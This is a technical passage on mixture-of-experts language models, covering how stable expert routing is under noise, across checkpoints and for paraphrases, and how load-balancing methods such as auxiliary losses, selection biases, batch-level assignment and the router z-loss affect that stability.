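Instability varied across Granite's layers. At a noise level of 0.01, Li and Wicker found that the least stable layers were 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31, counting from zero. They suggest that the first two layers are unstable because these layers receive nearly raw token vectors, but did not test this. The same experiment appears in a master's thesis, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), which describes the drop in stability as most dramatic in the final four layers and cautions that the pattern is specific to Granite.

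The averages in the table above cover only ten layers of each model, which Li and Wicker chose because they were the most sensitive. An average over all layers would probably be higher.

### Why an overlap of 0.650 and an agreement of 0.974 are not comparable

Li's thesis gives a mean overlap of 0.650 for the ordinary router. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, found that an ordinary linear router kept its highest-scoring expert for 97.4% of tokens under noise of 0.02. Since 0.02 looks like more noise than 0.005, the second router seems far more stable. The two experiments have little in common, however:

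| | Li | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Granite, fully trained, then fine-tuned on science questions | OLMoE design, trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens |
| Active experts | 8 of 40 | 8 of 64 |
| Where the noise enters | Before attention | At the router's input |
| Noise level | Probably 0.005 times the average vector length | 0.02 in each number |
| Length of the noise relative to the input | About 20% | About 2%, if the numbers have a typical size of 1 |
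| Layers | The most fragile | No selection described |
| Measure | Jaccard overlap of all eight experts | Agreement on the top expert |

The thesis gives no noise level for the 0.650, but Li and Wicker report the same value for Granite at a noise level of 0.005. The 2% for the other experiment assumes that the model normalises hidden states before the router, as models of this design usually do. If it does, the noise with the larger stated level was about ten times smaller relative to the input.

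Agreement on the top expert overstates the stability of a router with several active experts, because scores tend to crowd together near the cut-off. Yang and colleagues measured top-expert agreement of 0.974 and a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.968 across all eight experts. Swapping one of the eight lowers a token's overlap by only 0.22, so a mean of 0.968 could mean that 14% of tokens changed an expert, while 2.6% changed their top one.

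Even the two Jaccard figures, 0.650 and 0.968, don't show which router is more stable. A fair comparison would use the same text, add the same relative noise at the same point in each model, and average over comparable layers. Such a test could reverse the ranking.

### Comparing two checkpoints

To measure routing fluctuation, an engineer runs the same text through two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The simplest figure is the share of the $T$ tokens whose selection changed between checkpoints $a$ and $b$:

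$$F(a,b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[S_t^{(a)} \ne S_t^{(b)}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Nguyen and colleagues got their figure of up to 33% from such a comparison. They trained a six-layer model with 215 million parameters and 16 experts per layer for 60 epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. Depending on the layer, 10% to 33% of tokens changed experts between epochs 59 and 60, with the highest rates in the early layers.

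This result is weak evidence about the rate in a current large model, because Nguyen and colleagues trained their model on the same articles 60 times, whereas Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The measured rate also depends on the interval between comparisons. Here the interval was one pass over 103 million words, and a comparison after a tenth of that might have found far fewer changes.

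Comparing neighbouring checkpoints does not reveal whether the routing is drifting or only flickering. Suppose 2% of tokens change experts between each checkpoint and the next. If a different random 2% change each time and never change back, a third of all tokens will have changed after 20 intervals. If the same 2% switch back and forth between two experts, no more than 2% will ever differ. A comparison with the final checkpoint tells these apart:

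$$\text{saturation}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big|S_t^{(a)} \cap S_t^{(\text{final})}\big|}{k}$$

Router saturation is the average fraction of a token's final experts that the router already selects at checkpoint $a$. If the router's choices drift, saturation rises steadily towards 1 as training proceeds. If they flicker, it stays level, a little below 1, until the end. Saturation cannot guide decisions during training because computing it requires the final model.

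There are two ways to run either comparison. Running each checkpoint in full captures the effect of changes in earlier layers, which alter the hidden states the router receives. Feeding the same stored hidden states to both routers isolates the change in the router's own weights. If the first method finds many changed selections and the second finds few, the changes come mainly from the router's inputs, so freezing the router would not help much.

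Neither method detects changes within the experts. An expert may keep all its tokens while training considerably changes how it processes them, and the selections would still look perfectly stable.

### Plotting the margins

An engineer can plot the routing margins from a single run, without the second run that the noise and checkpoint tests need. For each layer, the plot shows $M(t)$, the share of tokens with a margin below $t$.

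If a change moves every score by less than $\delta$, the half-margin rule implies that only tokens with margins below $2\delta$ can change experts. The plotted value $M(2\delta)$ is therefore an upper limit on the share of tokens affected. For example, if a change in number format moves every score by less than 0.005 and 3% of tokens have margins below 0.01, at most 3% of tokens can change experts in that layer, provided its inputs are otherwise the same.

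The margin has to be measured at the cut-off, between the last expert selected and the first one left out. Yang and colleagues report the gap between the first- and second-ranked experts and count the tokens where it is below 0.2. A model with eight active experts normally runs both of those experts, so the relevant gap is between the eighth and ninth.

Margins from different kinds of router are not comparable either. X-MoE, one of the routers that Yang and colleagues trained, scores experts by the angle between vectors. These scores vary over a narrow range, so a gap of 0.2 is large. Under noise, X-MoE kept its top expert for 95.7% of tokens, and its overlap for all eight experts matched the linear router's, at 0.968. Judged by its margins alone, it would have looked extremely fragile, because the average gap between its top two experts was 0.07 and 94% of tokens fell below the threshold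 of 0.2.

For a linear router, the distance $d$ from the hidden state to the boundary between experts $i$ and $j$ avoids this problem of scale. It also predicts the outcome of a noise test. If noise of size $\sigma$ enters directly at the router, the chance that expert $j$ overtakes expert $i$ is

$$P(\text{overtake}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% at a distance of $\sigma$ and 2.3% at $2\sigma$. If tokens are spread evenly near the boundary, doubling a small amount of noise should therefore double the number of swaps.

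Li and Wicker's measurements do not follow this pattern. In Granite, the overlap lost to noise grew from 0.054 to 0.078 when the noise doubled, then jumped to 0.350 when the noise increased by a further factor of 2.5. Either the attention step or the size of the noise may be responsible, but their experiment does not show which. In either case, a result at one noise level does not reliably predict the result at another, so it is better to report the overlap lost across the full range of noise levels tested.

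Nguyen and colleagues instead use the entropy of the router's probabilities, which is high when the router spreads probability over many experts. They argue that high entropy suggests more fluctuation. This is reasonable when one expert is active, but it can fail when two are. If four experts have probabilities 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.79, yet small changes in the probabilities would not change the selected pair. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.0066, the entropy is only 0.12, but three experts are nearly tied for second place.

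### Paraphrases and word senses

Random noise does not correspond to any edit a person would make, so engineers also need tests with real changes to the text. A paraphrase is the obvious choice, but its tokens do not line up with the original's. One solution is to compare the experts chosen for words that appear in both versions. Another is to compare how often each expert runs over the whole sentence, although this misses cases where two tokens exchange experts, because the counts stay the same.

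Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* by looking at one word at a time. They ran two experiments on six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families.

The first experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" has one sense in a sentence about camping gear and another in a sentence about sound travelling over water. The second experiment replaced one word in a sentence and kept the rest. In a sentence about a "glorious" show, "splendid" roughly preserves the meaning, while "notable" changes it. In both experiments, the experimenters prompted the model to define the word in its context and supplied the start of the answer, which ended with the word itself. They then recorded which experts the model selected for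 that word.

The models have between 8 and 256 experts per layer, so Olson and colleagues corrected the overlap for chance. With $o$ shared experts, their score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

The chance-corrected overlap score is 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones. Mixtral selects two experts from eight, so sharing one of the two gives a score of 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight from 256, and sharing four of the eight gives 0.48. Half the experts are shared in both cases, but DeepSeek-R1 scores higher because that much overlap is less likely to occur by chance when there are more experts to choose from.

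All six models selected more of the same experts when the meaning stayed the same than when it changed. The differences were statistically significant in both experiments and largest in the middle layers, but they averaged only a few hundredths on this scale. Routing therefore depends partly on meaning, whereas earlier studies found that it depended mainly on the token. The effect tended to grow with model size, although it was strong in Llama 4 Scout for a model of its size, and six models that differ in many other ways cannot establish a trend.

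The difference between the two conditions is more informative about stability than the overlap in either one. A router that always picks the same experts would score 1 for both same and different senses, and the difference of zero would show that it doesn't respond to meaning. A good router should change some experts when "carry" changes its meaning, so this test shouldn't reward the highest possible overlap.

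The correction for chance assumes that the router uses all experts equally. If a fraction $p_i$ of tokens selects expert $i$, two unrelated tokens share $\sum_i p_i^2$ experts on average, which is more than $k^2/N$ whenever the load is uneven. Suppose a Mixtral layer used only four of its eight experts, equally often and at random. Two unrelated tokens would then share one expert on average and score 0.33 instead of 0. Replacing $k^2/N$ with $\sum_i p_i^2$ corrects for the uneven load.

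### Comparing consecutive tokens

A further measure compares each token's experts with those of the next token in the text:

$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{|S_t \cap S_{t+1}|}{k}$$

Reusing experts from one token to the next matters for speed when the experts do not all fit in a chip's fast memory. If the next token uses the same experts, the program does not have to load new ones, which is why Zhu and colleagues designed ReMoE to encourage reuse. Reuse is a weaker measure of stability than the others because consecutive tokens, such as "sound" and "carries", are different inputs and may need different experts for good reasons.

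Reuse also conflicts with load balance over short stretches of text. Consider a window of $M$ consecutive tokens in which every expert receives the same number of tokens, $Mk/N$. An expert that receives $n$ tokens can be reused from one token to the next at most $n - 1$ times. Adding this up over all $N$ experts gives the highest possible overlap:

$$C_{\max} = \frac{M - N/k}{M - 1}$$

With eight active experts out of 64, perfect balance over each window of eight tokens allows no reuse within the window. Balance over 16 tokens allows an overlap of at most 0.53, and balance over 1,024 tokens allows 0.99. A router can therefore reuse experts heavily and still balance its load over a long document, for example by using one group of experts for a passage of French and another for a passage of code. It cannot do so if developers require balance within each sentence. In that case, a low $C$ may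 reflect the balancing rule rather than the router's sensitivity.

### Weighing a swap by its effect

All these overlaps count every swap equally. They treat a swap between two experts that compute nearly the same output as a failure, and they give the expert with the largest gate weight no more importance than the one with the smallest. A simple improvement is to add up the gate weight that the two selections have in common:

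$$J_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(g_i, g_i')$$

where an unselected expert has a gate weight of 0 and the weights add up to 1. In the earlier example with experts A, B, C and D, replacing B with C gave a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. The weighted overlap is 0.73, because A kept most of the weight.

This still counts a swap between near-duplicates as a loss. To avoid that, the engineer has to compare outputs. The hidden state stays fixed while the layer runs once with the experts in $S$, giving $h$, and once with those in $S'$, giving $h'$. The relative change is

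$$r = \frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Keeping the hidden state fixed excludes the experts' ordinary response to the noise from $r$. The test takes more compute than counting overlaps, since the program must run experts it would normally skip, but a few thousand tokens are usually enough to tell harmless swaps from large ones.

A large change in one layer's output may not harm the model's answers. Li and Wicker tested this in Granite by making expert selection partly random in one layer at a time. They drew eight experts at random, with the odds strongly favouring those with high scores. Accuracy fell significantly when they did this in the first two layers, but stayed about the same in the middle and later layers. The final four layers had been among the most fragile under noise, so much of their instability may be harmless for this task. The first two layers are a greater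 concern, because their selections changed easily and the changes reduced accuracy.

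## Balancing the load on experts

Training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts, so large models usually include a method for spreading tokens over the experts. These methods change which experts a token gets and can make that choice either more or less stable.

### How a few experts take over

Load imbalance reinforces itself partly because the size of an expert's training updates is proportional to its gate weight. If one expert has a gate weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first gets updates nine times as large for the same error. As it improves, training raises its score. Experts outside the top $k$ get no update. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure these models, notes that without a countermeasure, routers usually send tokens to only a small subset of the experts.

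Softmax then makes it hard for a neglected expert to recover. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, work out how slow the recovery is. Suppose a layer mixes two experts with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the loss falls by $\Delta$ for each unit of probability that moves from the second expert to the first. Training raises the first expert's score at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$ and lowers the second's at the same rate. Softmax turns the change in scores into a change in probability, which brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ a second time:

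$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

At $p = 0.5$, the probability rises at a rate of $0.125\Delta$. At $p = 0.01$, the rate is about $0.0002\Delta$, more than 600 times slower, although the expert's advantage is the same. An expert takes about twelve times as long to return to a probability of 0.05 from 0.001 as from 0.01.

With more than two experts, a neglected expert can also gain when its competitors do badly. If $x$ is its probability,

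$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\Big[\Lambda + x\Big(1+\sum_k w_k^2\Big)\Delta\Big]$$

Here $w_k$ is each competitor's share of the remaining probability, and $\Delta$ is the neglected expert's advantage over their weighted average. $\Lambda$ is the covariance between the competitors' shares and their loss gradients. It is positive when the most heavily used competitors are also the ones that would raise the loss most if used more. Training then takes probability away from them, and some of it goes to the neglected expert even if that expert has no advantage. The term with $\Delta$ shrinks as $x$ does, but $\Lambda$ does not have to. If $\Lambda$ stays roughly constant and dominates, the climb from 0.001 takes only about 2.4 times as long as the climb from 0.01.

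These equations describe a layer that mixes all its experts. In a top-k layer with rescaled gate weights, an expert that falls behind has more difficulty recovering, because the prediction loss gives an unselected expert's score no gradient. Such an expert can be selected again only if something else changes, for example if its competitors' scores fall or the hidden states shift.

Xu and colleagues also prove that in a simple model, where the experts keep learning and every input has the same target, the router ends up giving each expert some probability. But if the experts learn slowly, the router can first concentrate on a few of them for a long time, possibly longer than a training run.

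To test how neglected experts recover, researchers trained a six-layer Transformer with eight experts per layer, two of them active, on news text without any balancing. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4% and counted the steps until it was back above 5% at two consecutive checks. Recovery took about 800 steps on average in ordinary training, counting experts that never recovered as 1,024 steps, the length of the experiment. The researchers then repeated the runs after removing the difference between the gradients that one class of news stories gave to the neglected expert and to a strong competitor. This delayed recovery by 44 steps, or by 59 with a capacity limit. The difference therefore helps recovery, but it accounts for only a small part of the recovery time.

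Developers can also repair a collapsed router by hand. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer, in which routing occasionally collapsed in some early layers. The developers overwrote each collapsed router and its selection biases with those of a neighbouring, still-balanced layer, and saw no further collapse.

### The balancing loss

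A balancing loss penalises uneven load during training, before experts stop being selected. For a batch of $T$ tokens, let $f_i$ be the fraction of all selections that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average softmax probability that the router gives it. Each sums to 1 over the $N$ experts.

A natural measure of imbalance is $\sum_i f_i^2$, which reaches its minimum of $1/N$ when all experts have the same load. But $f_i$ comes from counting, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The Switch Transformer therefore replaces one of the two factors with $P_i$, which changes smoothly with the scores. Multiplying by $N$ makes the value at perfect balance 1 for any number of experts:

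$$B = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Training adds $\alpha B$ to the prediction loss, where $\alpha$ is a small weight. Suppose four experts have loads $f = (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125)$ and average probabilities $P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. Then

$$B = 4\,(0.2 + 0.075 + 0.025 + 0.0125) = 1.25$$

compared with 1 at balance.

Training treats the counts $f_i$ as constants. If $p_{t,i}$ is the probability that the router gives expert $i$ for token $t$, the gradient for that token's score is

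$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial s_{t,i}} = \frac{N}{T}\,p_{t,i}\Big(f_i - \sum_j p_{t,j} f_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average load of the experts, weighted by this token's probabilities. Training lowers the scores of experts whose load is above this average and raises the others. For a token whose probabilities equal the batch averages in the example, the weighted average load is 0.3125, and the gradients (times $T$) are 0.30, −0.075, −0.15 and −0.075. The third expert's gradient is twice as large as the fourth's, although both have the same load, because its probability is twice as high. An expert with a probability near zero gets almost no gradient, so the balancing loss is better at preventing collapse than at reversing it.

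The gradient doesn't depend on how well an expert handles the token, so it lowers a busy expert's score even for the tokens it processes best. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a large weight can harm the model when balancing conflicts with specialisation in this way. The blog series *MoE World Tour* adds that the gradient is only approximate because of the counts and may have effects other than balancing.

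A low value of $B$ doesn't prove that the load is balanced, either. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing does not minimise this loss. Suppose a router with two experts gives one token probabilities of almost 1 and 0, and three other tokens probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. With one active expert, the loads are 0.25 and 0.75, but $B$ is about 0.88, which is lower than at perfect balance. In this case, the gradient still pushes the router in the right direction, towards the less busy expert.

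### How many tokens have to balance

The effect of the loss depends on which tokens the program counts together. Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches. Different chips process these separately, and each may contain only a few texts. Computing the loss for each micro-batch penalises the router for sending a page of code mainly to a few experts, even if other texts in the full batch use the remaining experts.

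Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, added up the counts from all chips before computing the loss. The chips have to exchange only one count per expert. When they could not process the whole batch at once, a running total of the counts gave nearly the same result. Balancing over more sequences (texts of 4,096 tokens) lowered perplexity at every model size:

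| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow balancing | Perplexity | Wide balancing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 sequences | 8.167 | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 sequences | 7.347 | 512 sequences | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 512 sequences | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 128 sequences | 5.779 |

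A larger group also gives a more precise estimate of each expert's load, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the experimenters computed the loads from a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, so the variety of the text matters more than the number of tokens. Weakening the penalty helped much less. With four sequences, cutting its weight from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it further to 0.001 gave 8.159.

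The number of sequences over which load is balanced also matters early in training. A model that switched from 2 sequences to 512 after a tenth of its training reached a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for one that used 512 throughout and 7.383 for one that used 2 throughout. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the routers' choice of experts settling early on.

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so they knew in advance what a sensible division of labour would look like. Across 98 configurations and four balancing methods, counting each expert's load over more sequences let experts specialise by language while still sharing the load. When the count covered enough sequences, the choice of method made little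 difference. They then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower validation loss than balancing over four, although the load was equally even in both.

### Adding a bias to the selection

DeepSeek's selection bias balances the load without a penalty. Let $c_{t,i}$ be expert $i$'s score for token $t$ after the sigmoid or a similar function. The algorithm in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* works as follows:

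1. Set the bias $b_i$ of every expert to 0.
2. For each token, select the $k$ experts with the highest values of $c_{t,i} + b_i$.
3. Compute the gate weights from $c_{t,i}$ alone.
4. After the batch, count the tokens $n_i$ that each expert received and compute the average $\bar n$.
5. Lower the bias of every expert above the average by a fixed step $u$, and raise the bias of every expert below it by $u$.

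The last step is

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_i)$$

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a step of $u = 0.001$. Suppose a token's last place in the selection is between expert A, with a score of 0.600, and expert B, with 0.597. A is overloaded and B is underloaded in two batches in a row:

| | A's score plus bias | B's score plus bias | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.600 | 0.597 | A |
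| After one update | 0.599 | 0.598 | A |
| After two updates | 0.598 | 0.599 | B |

Expert B replaces expert A even if the token's hidden state and the router's weights have not changed. If B is overloaded and A underloaded in the next batch, a single update brings A back. The selection bias can therefore cause routing fluctuation by itself.

One update moves each biased score by at most 0.001, so by the half-margin rule it can change the selection only for tokens with a margin of at most 0.002 between their biased scores. But updates in the same direction add up, and 100 of them can move two experts' biases apart by 0.2. The updates also use only the sign of the imbalance, so the biases keep moving by full steps even when the load is almost even.

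In DeepSeek's experiments, adjusting the biases in steps of 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly at first, while steps of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training and worsened the balance. Making the step proportional to the imbalance evened out the load slightly more, but perplexity was 9.51 to 9.53 instead of 9.50.

The same experiments compared the bias with a balancing loss. In a model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 9.50 with the bias and 9.56 with the loss, and the busiest expert's load exceeded the average by 4% with the bias and 72% with the loss. In a model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity was 7.92 with the bias and 7.97 with the loss, and the excess load was 4% and 52%, respectively.

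The number of tokens counted together may explain the gain in perplexity. When Qiu and colleagues counted tokens over four sequences for both methods, the bias gave a worse perplexity than the loss (8.521 against 8.167). Over 512 sequences, the two were close (8.080 and 8.038). Falke and colleagues also found the methods about equal when both used counts from the same tokens.

The bias responds only to totals over the batch, so a single long text can still overload a few experts. DeepSeek-V4 therefore adds a balancing loss within each sequence, with a weight of 0.0001, meant to prevent only extreme imbalance.

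### Assigning a whole batch at once

Some methods enforce the balance directly, by dividing up the tokens of a batch under a quota. BASE layers, a design from 2021, send each token to one expert and choose the assignment with the highest total score:

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{t,i} s_{t,i}\,z_{t,i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_{t,i} = 1,\qquad \sum_t z_{t,i} = \frac{T}{N}$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is 1 if token $t$ goes to expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. Falke and colleagues describe an auction algorithm that assigns exactly $T/N$ tokens to each expert.

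Suppose two experts, A and B, share four tokens from four separate documents, so that attention carries nothing between them. The numbers show how much higher A scores than B for each token:

| Batch | Tokens and their preference for A | Sent to A | Sent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | river 0.9, stream 0.8, bank 0.3, loan −0.6 | river, stream | bank, loan |
| Second | river 0.9, interest −0.5, bank 0.3, loan −0.6 | river, bank | interest, loan |

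The hidden state of "bank" is identical in both batches, and expert A scores higher than B for it in both. In the first batch, "bank" still goes to B because A can take only two tokens and two others have priority.

Optimal transport gives an approximate version of the same assignment. The program turns the scores into a table of positive numbers with one row per token and one column per expert. It then rescales the rows so that each token's shares add to 1, rescales the columns so that all experts have equal totals, and repeats both steps. This procedure, Sinkhorn's algorithm, makes the load nearly even, but it too depends on the whole batch.

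An auction sets a price for each expert and sends each token to the expert with the highest score minus price. A selection bias is the negative of a price. A's price minus B's must be between 0.3 and 0.8 in the first batch, and between −0.5 and 0.3 in the second. BASE layers compute prices from the current batch, whereas DeepSeek's algorithm uses biases carried over from earlier batches, so the other tokens in a batch cannot change which experts its selection bias gives a token in that batch.

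For Kimi K3, which has 896 routed experts, Moonshot uses quantile balancing, which computes each bias directly from the distribution of the scores instead of adjusting it by a fixed step. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that a small fixed step adapts slowly, while a large one makes the load oscillate. With two experts, for example, the right offset is the median difference between the two experts' scores across tokens, which sends half the tokens to each expert. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot proves that quantile balancing can in theory reach perfect balance.

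In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the $kT/N$ tokens for which it has the highest scores, instead of each token picking its experts. The load is perfectly even, but one token may get many experts and another none. A later token can also displace an earlier one from an expert's selection, so the routing depends on later tokens in the same text. This is a serious problem for a language model, which has to predict those later tokens.

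DeepSeek's researchers calculated how much information can leak from later tokens to earlier ones. In a model with nine layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, the assignment can carry about 50 bits per token, while identifying one word in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. During generation the later tokens don't exist yet, so the model cannot make the same selection as in training.

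Capacity limits create a milder form of dependence on the batch. Falke and colleagues found that the limits also prevented specialisation. When the limit was strict, strong balancing over few sequences gave the lowest loss, because it was the only way to avoid dropping many tokens.

With the weights held fixed, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | How it evens out the load | Can other tokens in the batch change a token's experts? |
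|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | Changes the router's weights after the batch | No |
| Selection bias from earlier batches | Shifts all tokens' scores for an expert equally | No |
| BASE layers and Sinkhorn's algorithm | Divide up the current batch | Yes |
| Expert choice | Lets each expert pick from the current batch | Yes, including later tokens in the text |
| Capacity limit | Drops tokens above the limit | Yes |

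A developer can remove the quotas after training and send each token to its highest-scoring experts. Routing then no longer depends on the batch, but it differs from the routing used in training.

### What recent open models use

Most recent reports describe a selection bias, often with a weak balancing loss within each sequence:

| Model | Main method | Additional balancing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Selection bias, step 0.001 | Sequence loss, weight 0.0001 |
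| Motif 3 | Selection bias, step 0.001 | Sequence loss, weight 0.0001, and up to 0.00024 in early layers |
| Beam | Selection bias, step 0.001 at first | Sequence loss |
| Kimi K3 | Selection bias from quantile balancing | – |
| Qwen3 | Balancing loss over the global batch | – |

The entry for Qwen3 comes from the conference version of *Demons in the Detail*. In DeepSeek-V4, the first three mixture-of-experts layers select experts with a fixed rule based on the token's identity, rather than with scores.

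Beam's developers instead keep the bias step constant during warm-up and then gradually shrink it to zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that they suspected constant updates do harm once the routing has largely settled. This fits the example of experts A and B, where late updates only moved a token back and forth. Motif Technologies likewise cut the step to 0.0001 when it fine-tuned its model after pre-training.

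### Does balancing make routing steadier?

Balancing keeps the router from collapsing onto a few experts, which would leave few real choices to keep stable. But requiring equal loads can also send similar tokens to different experts. In a layer with 384 experts, six of them active for each token, each expert's fair share is 1.6% of the tokens. If 5% of all tokens are commas with nearly identical hidden states, and they all go to the same six experts, each of those experts receives more than three times its fair share. Perfect balance requires spreading the commas over at least 20 experts.

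The router can send commas to different experts only by using small differences between their scores. The boundaries between selections then run through a dense group of tokens, and many of these tokens have small margins. Balancing over a larger batch doesn't solve this, because commas are just as common there. DeepSeek-V4's fixed rule instead sends every comma to the same experts, which leaves the load uneven.

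In Kimi K3, the load-balancing bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens in some layers, according to Jin, Li and colleagues (2026). Occasionally it promotes an expert that the scores alone would have ranked below 400th. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports that removing the bias from Kimi-VL, a model that processes images and text, raised the share of image-token selections going to the eight most-used experts in each layer from 27% to 54%. The model's behaviour did not change, so many of the swaps that the bias had caused were harmless.

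A balancing loss can also interfere with what the router learns. In ordinary training, the router's row for an expert gradually comes to resemble the inputs the expert processes. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) finds that balancing losses disturb this process because their gradients change the rows directly. The researchers built a router that keeps a running average of each expert's inputs and balances the load with a bias. With this router, the busiest expert's excess load was 3.7%, compared with 8.4% for a learned router with a bias and 52.6% for one with a balancing loss. The averages should fit typical tokens well but rare tokens poorly, and the researchers suggest that this explains a gap in perplexity.

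The best evidence that balancing can help comes from comparing narrow and wide counts. With narrow balancing, Qiu and colleagues' models used their experts about equally for code, mathematics and literature. With wide balancing, the models relied on different experts for different subjects, and the router gave the selected experts a larger share of its probability. This suggests clearer preferences, although the selected experts' total share doesn't measure the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out.

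These results strongly support the claim that narrow balancing pushes related tokens apart and that wide balancing largely avoids this. They measure specialisation and load, so they do not establish that a widely balanced router is less sensitive to small changes in its input. A direct test would be to train the same model with narrow and with wide balancing and compare the two versions under the same noise. Some newer methods aim to balance the load while keeping similar tokens together.

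### Gains in speed and gains in quality

The clearest benefit of balancing is speed, because chips that finish early have to wait for the busiest one. If each expert has its own chip and the time depends only on the number of tokens, cutting the busiest expert's excess load from 72% to 4%, as in DeepSeek's smaller model, would shorten the expert step by about 40%. Perplexity improved by less than 1% in the same comparison.

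Balancing can improve a model's quality while slowing its training. In the largest model that Qiu and colleagues trained, wide balancing lowered perplexity but raised the time per training step from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds, mostly because the load on individual groups of chips became less even. Adding a narrow balancing loss with 1% of the main weight cut the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

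An even load does not guarantee that the experts are useful. Jin and colleagues trained models with 768 experts per layer, eight of them active. In the lowest layers, the experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their starting size, while the loss and the load looked normal. Switching off all the routed experts in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality. A stability test on such a layer would be meaningless, because the router's choice of experts makes almost no difference to quality.

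Li, Jin and colleagues describe another hidden failure, in which all experts receive their fair share of tokens but learn to respond to similar tokens. Token counts cannot detect this, so the developers of Motif 3 also averaged each expert's output over its tokens and compared each pair of averages, treating a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of severe redundancy. They also compared the size of each expert's output matrix with the median in its layer. They took a sharp drop below half the median as a sign that at least one expert might be dying, even if it still received as many tokens as the rest.

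## Limiting the router's scores and allowing for noise in them

An even load across experts is a poor indicator of how close each token is to switching experts. Several remedies therefore change how the router's scores are computed or used, by limiting their size, computing them at higher precision or allowing for errors in them.

### The router z-loss

Zoph, Bello and colleagues introduced the router z-loss in *ST-MoE* (2022), a study of how to train sparse models without the loss diverging. It penalises large router scores. For $T$ tokens,

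$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_{t,i}}\Big)^2$$

The logarithm is close to the highest score when that score is well above the others. For the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 in the earlier example, the logarithm is 2.56, and its square adds 6.55 to the sum. If all four scores were 100 higher, the square would add about 10,500. Training adds the z-loss to the prediction loss with a small weight, usually 0.001.

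The penalty addresses a rounding problem. The bfloat16 number format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. Scores of 129.4 and 128.6 both become 129. Their softmax weights change from 0.69 and 0.31 to 0.50 each, and the ranking of the two experts is lost. Scores of 1.4 and 0.6 have the same gap, but the format's steps are less than 0.01 at that size, so the weights barely change.

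In the *ST-MoE* experiments, four of six ordinary training runs were stable, compared with all three runs that used the z-loss. This is weak evidence by itself, because three runs would all be stable 30% of the time if each had a two-thirds chance of being stable. The z-loss did not harm quality: the average prediction loss was 1.741 with it and 1.755 without it. Strictly limiting the size of weight updates also stabilised all three runs in which it was tried, but it raised the loss to 4.206. Zoph and colleagues went on to train a model with 269 billion parameters using the z-loss. They judged stability by whether the loss diverged, not by how often tokens changed experts.

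Recent work treats the z-loss as standard but not essential. Li's 2025 thesis describes it as a way to keep the router from becoming overconfident early in training. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used it for their language models but not for their image models. Motif Technologies does not list it among the loss terms for Motif 3.

### Why smaller scores do not make the choice steadier

Halving every number in the router's matrix halves all the scores and the margins between them. It also halves how much a given change in the hidden state moves each score, so the same tokens change experts as before. In the formula for the distance to a boundary, $(s_i - s_j)/\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert$, the numerator and the denominator both halve, so the distance stays the same.

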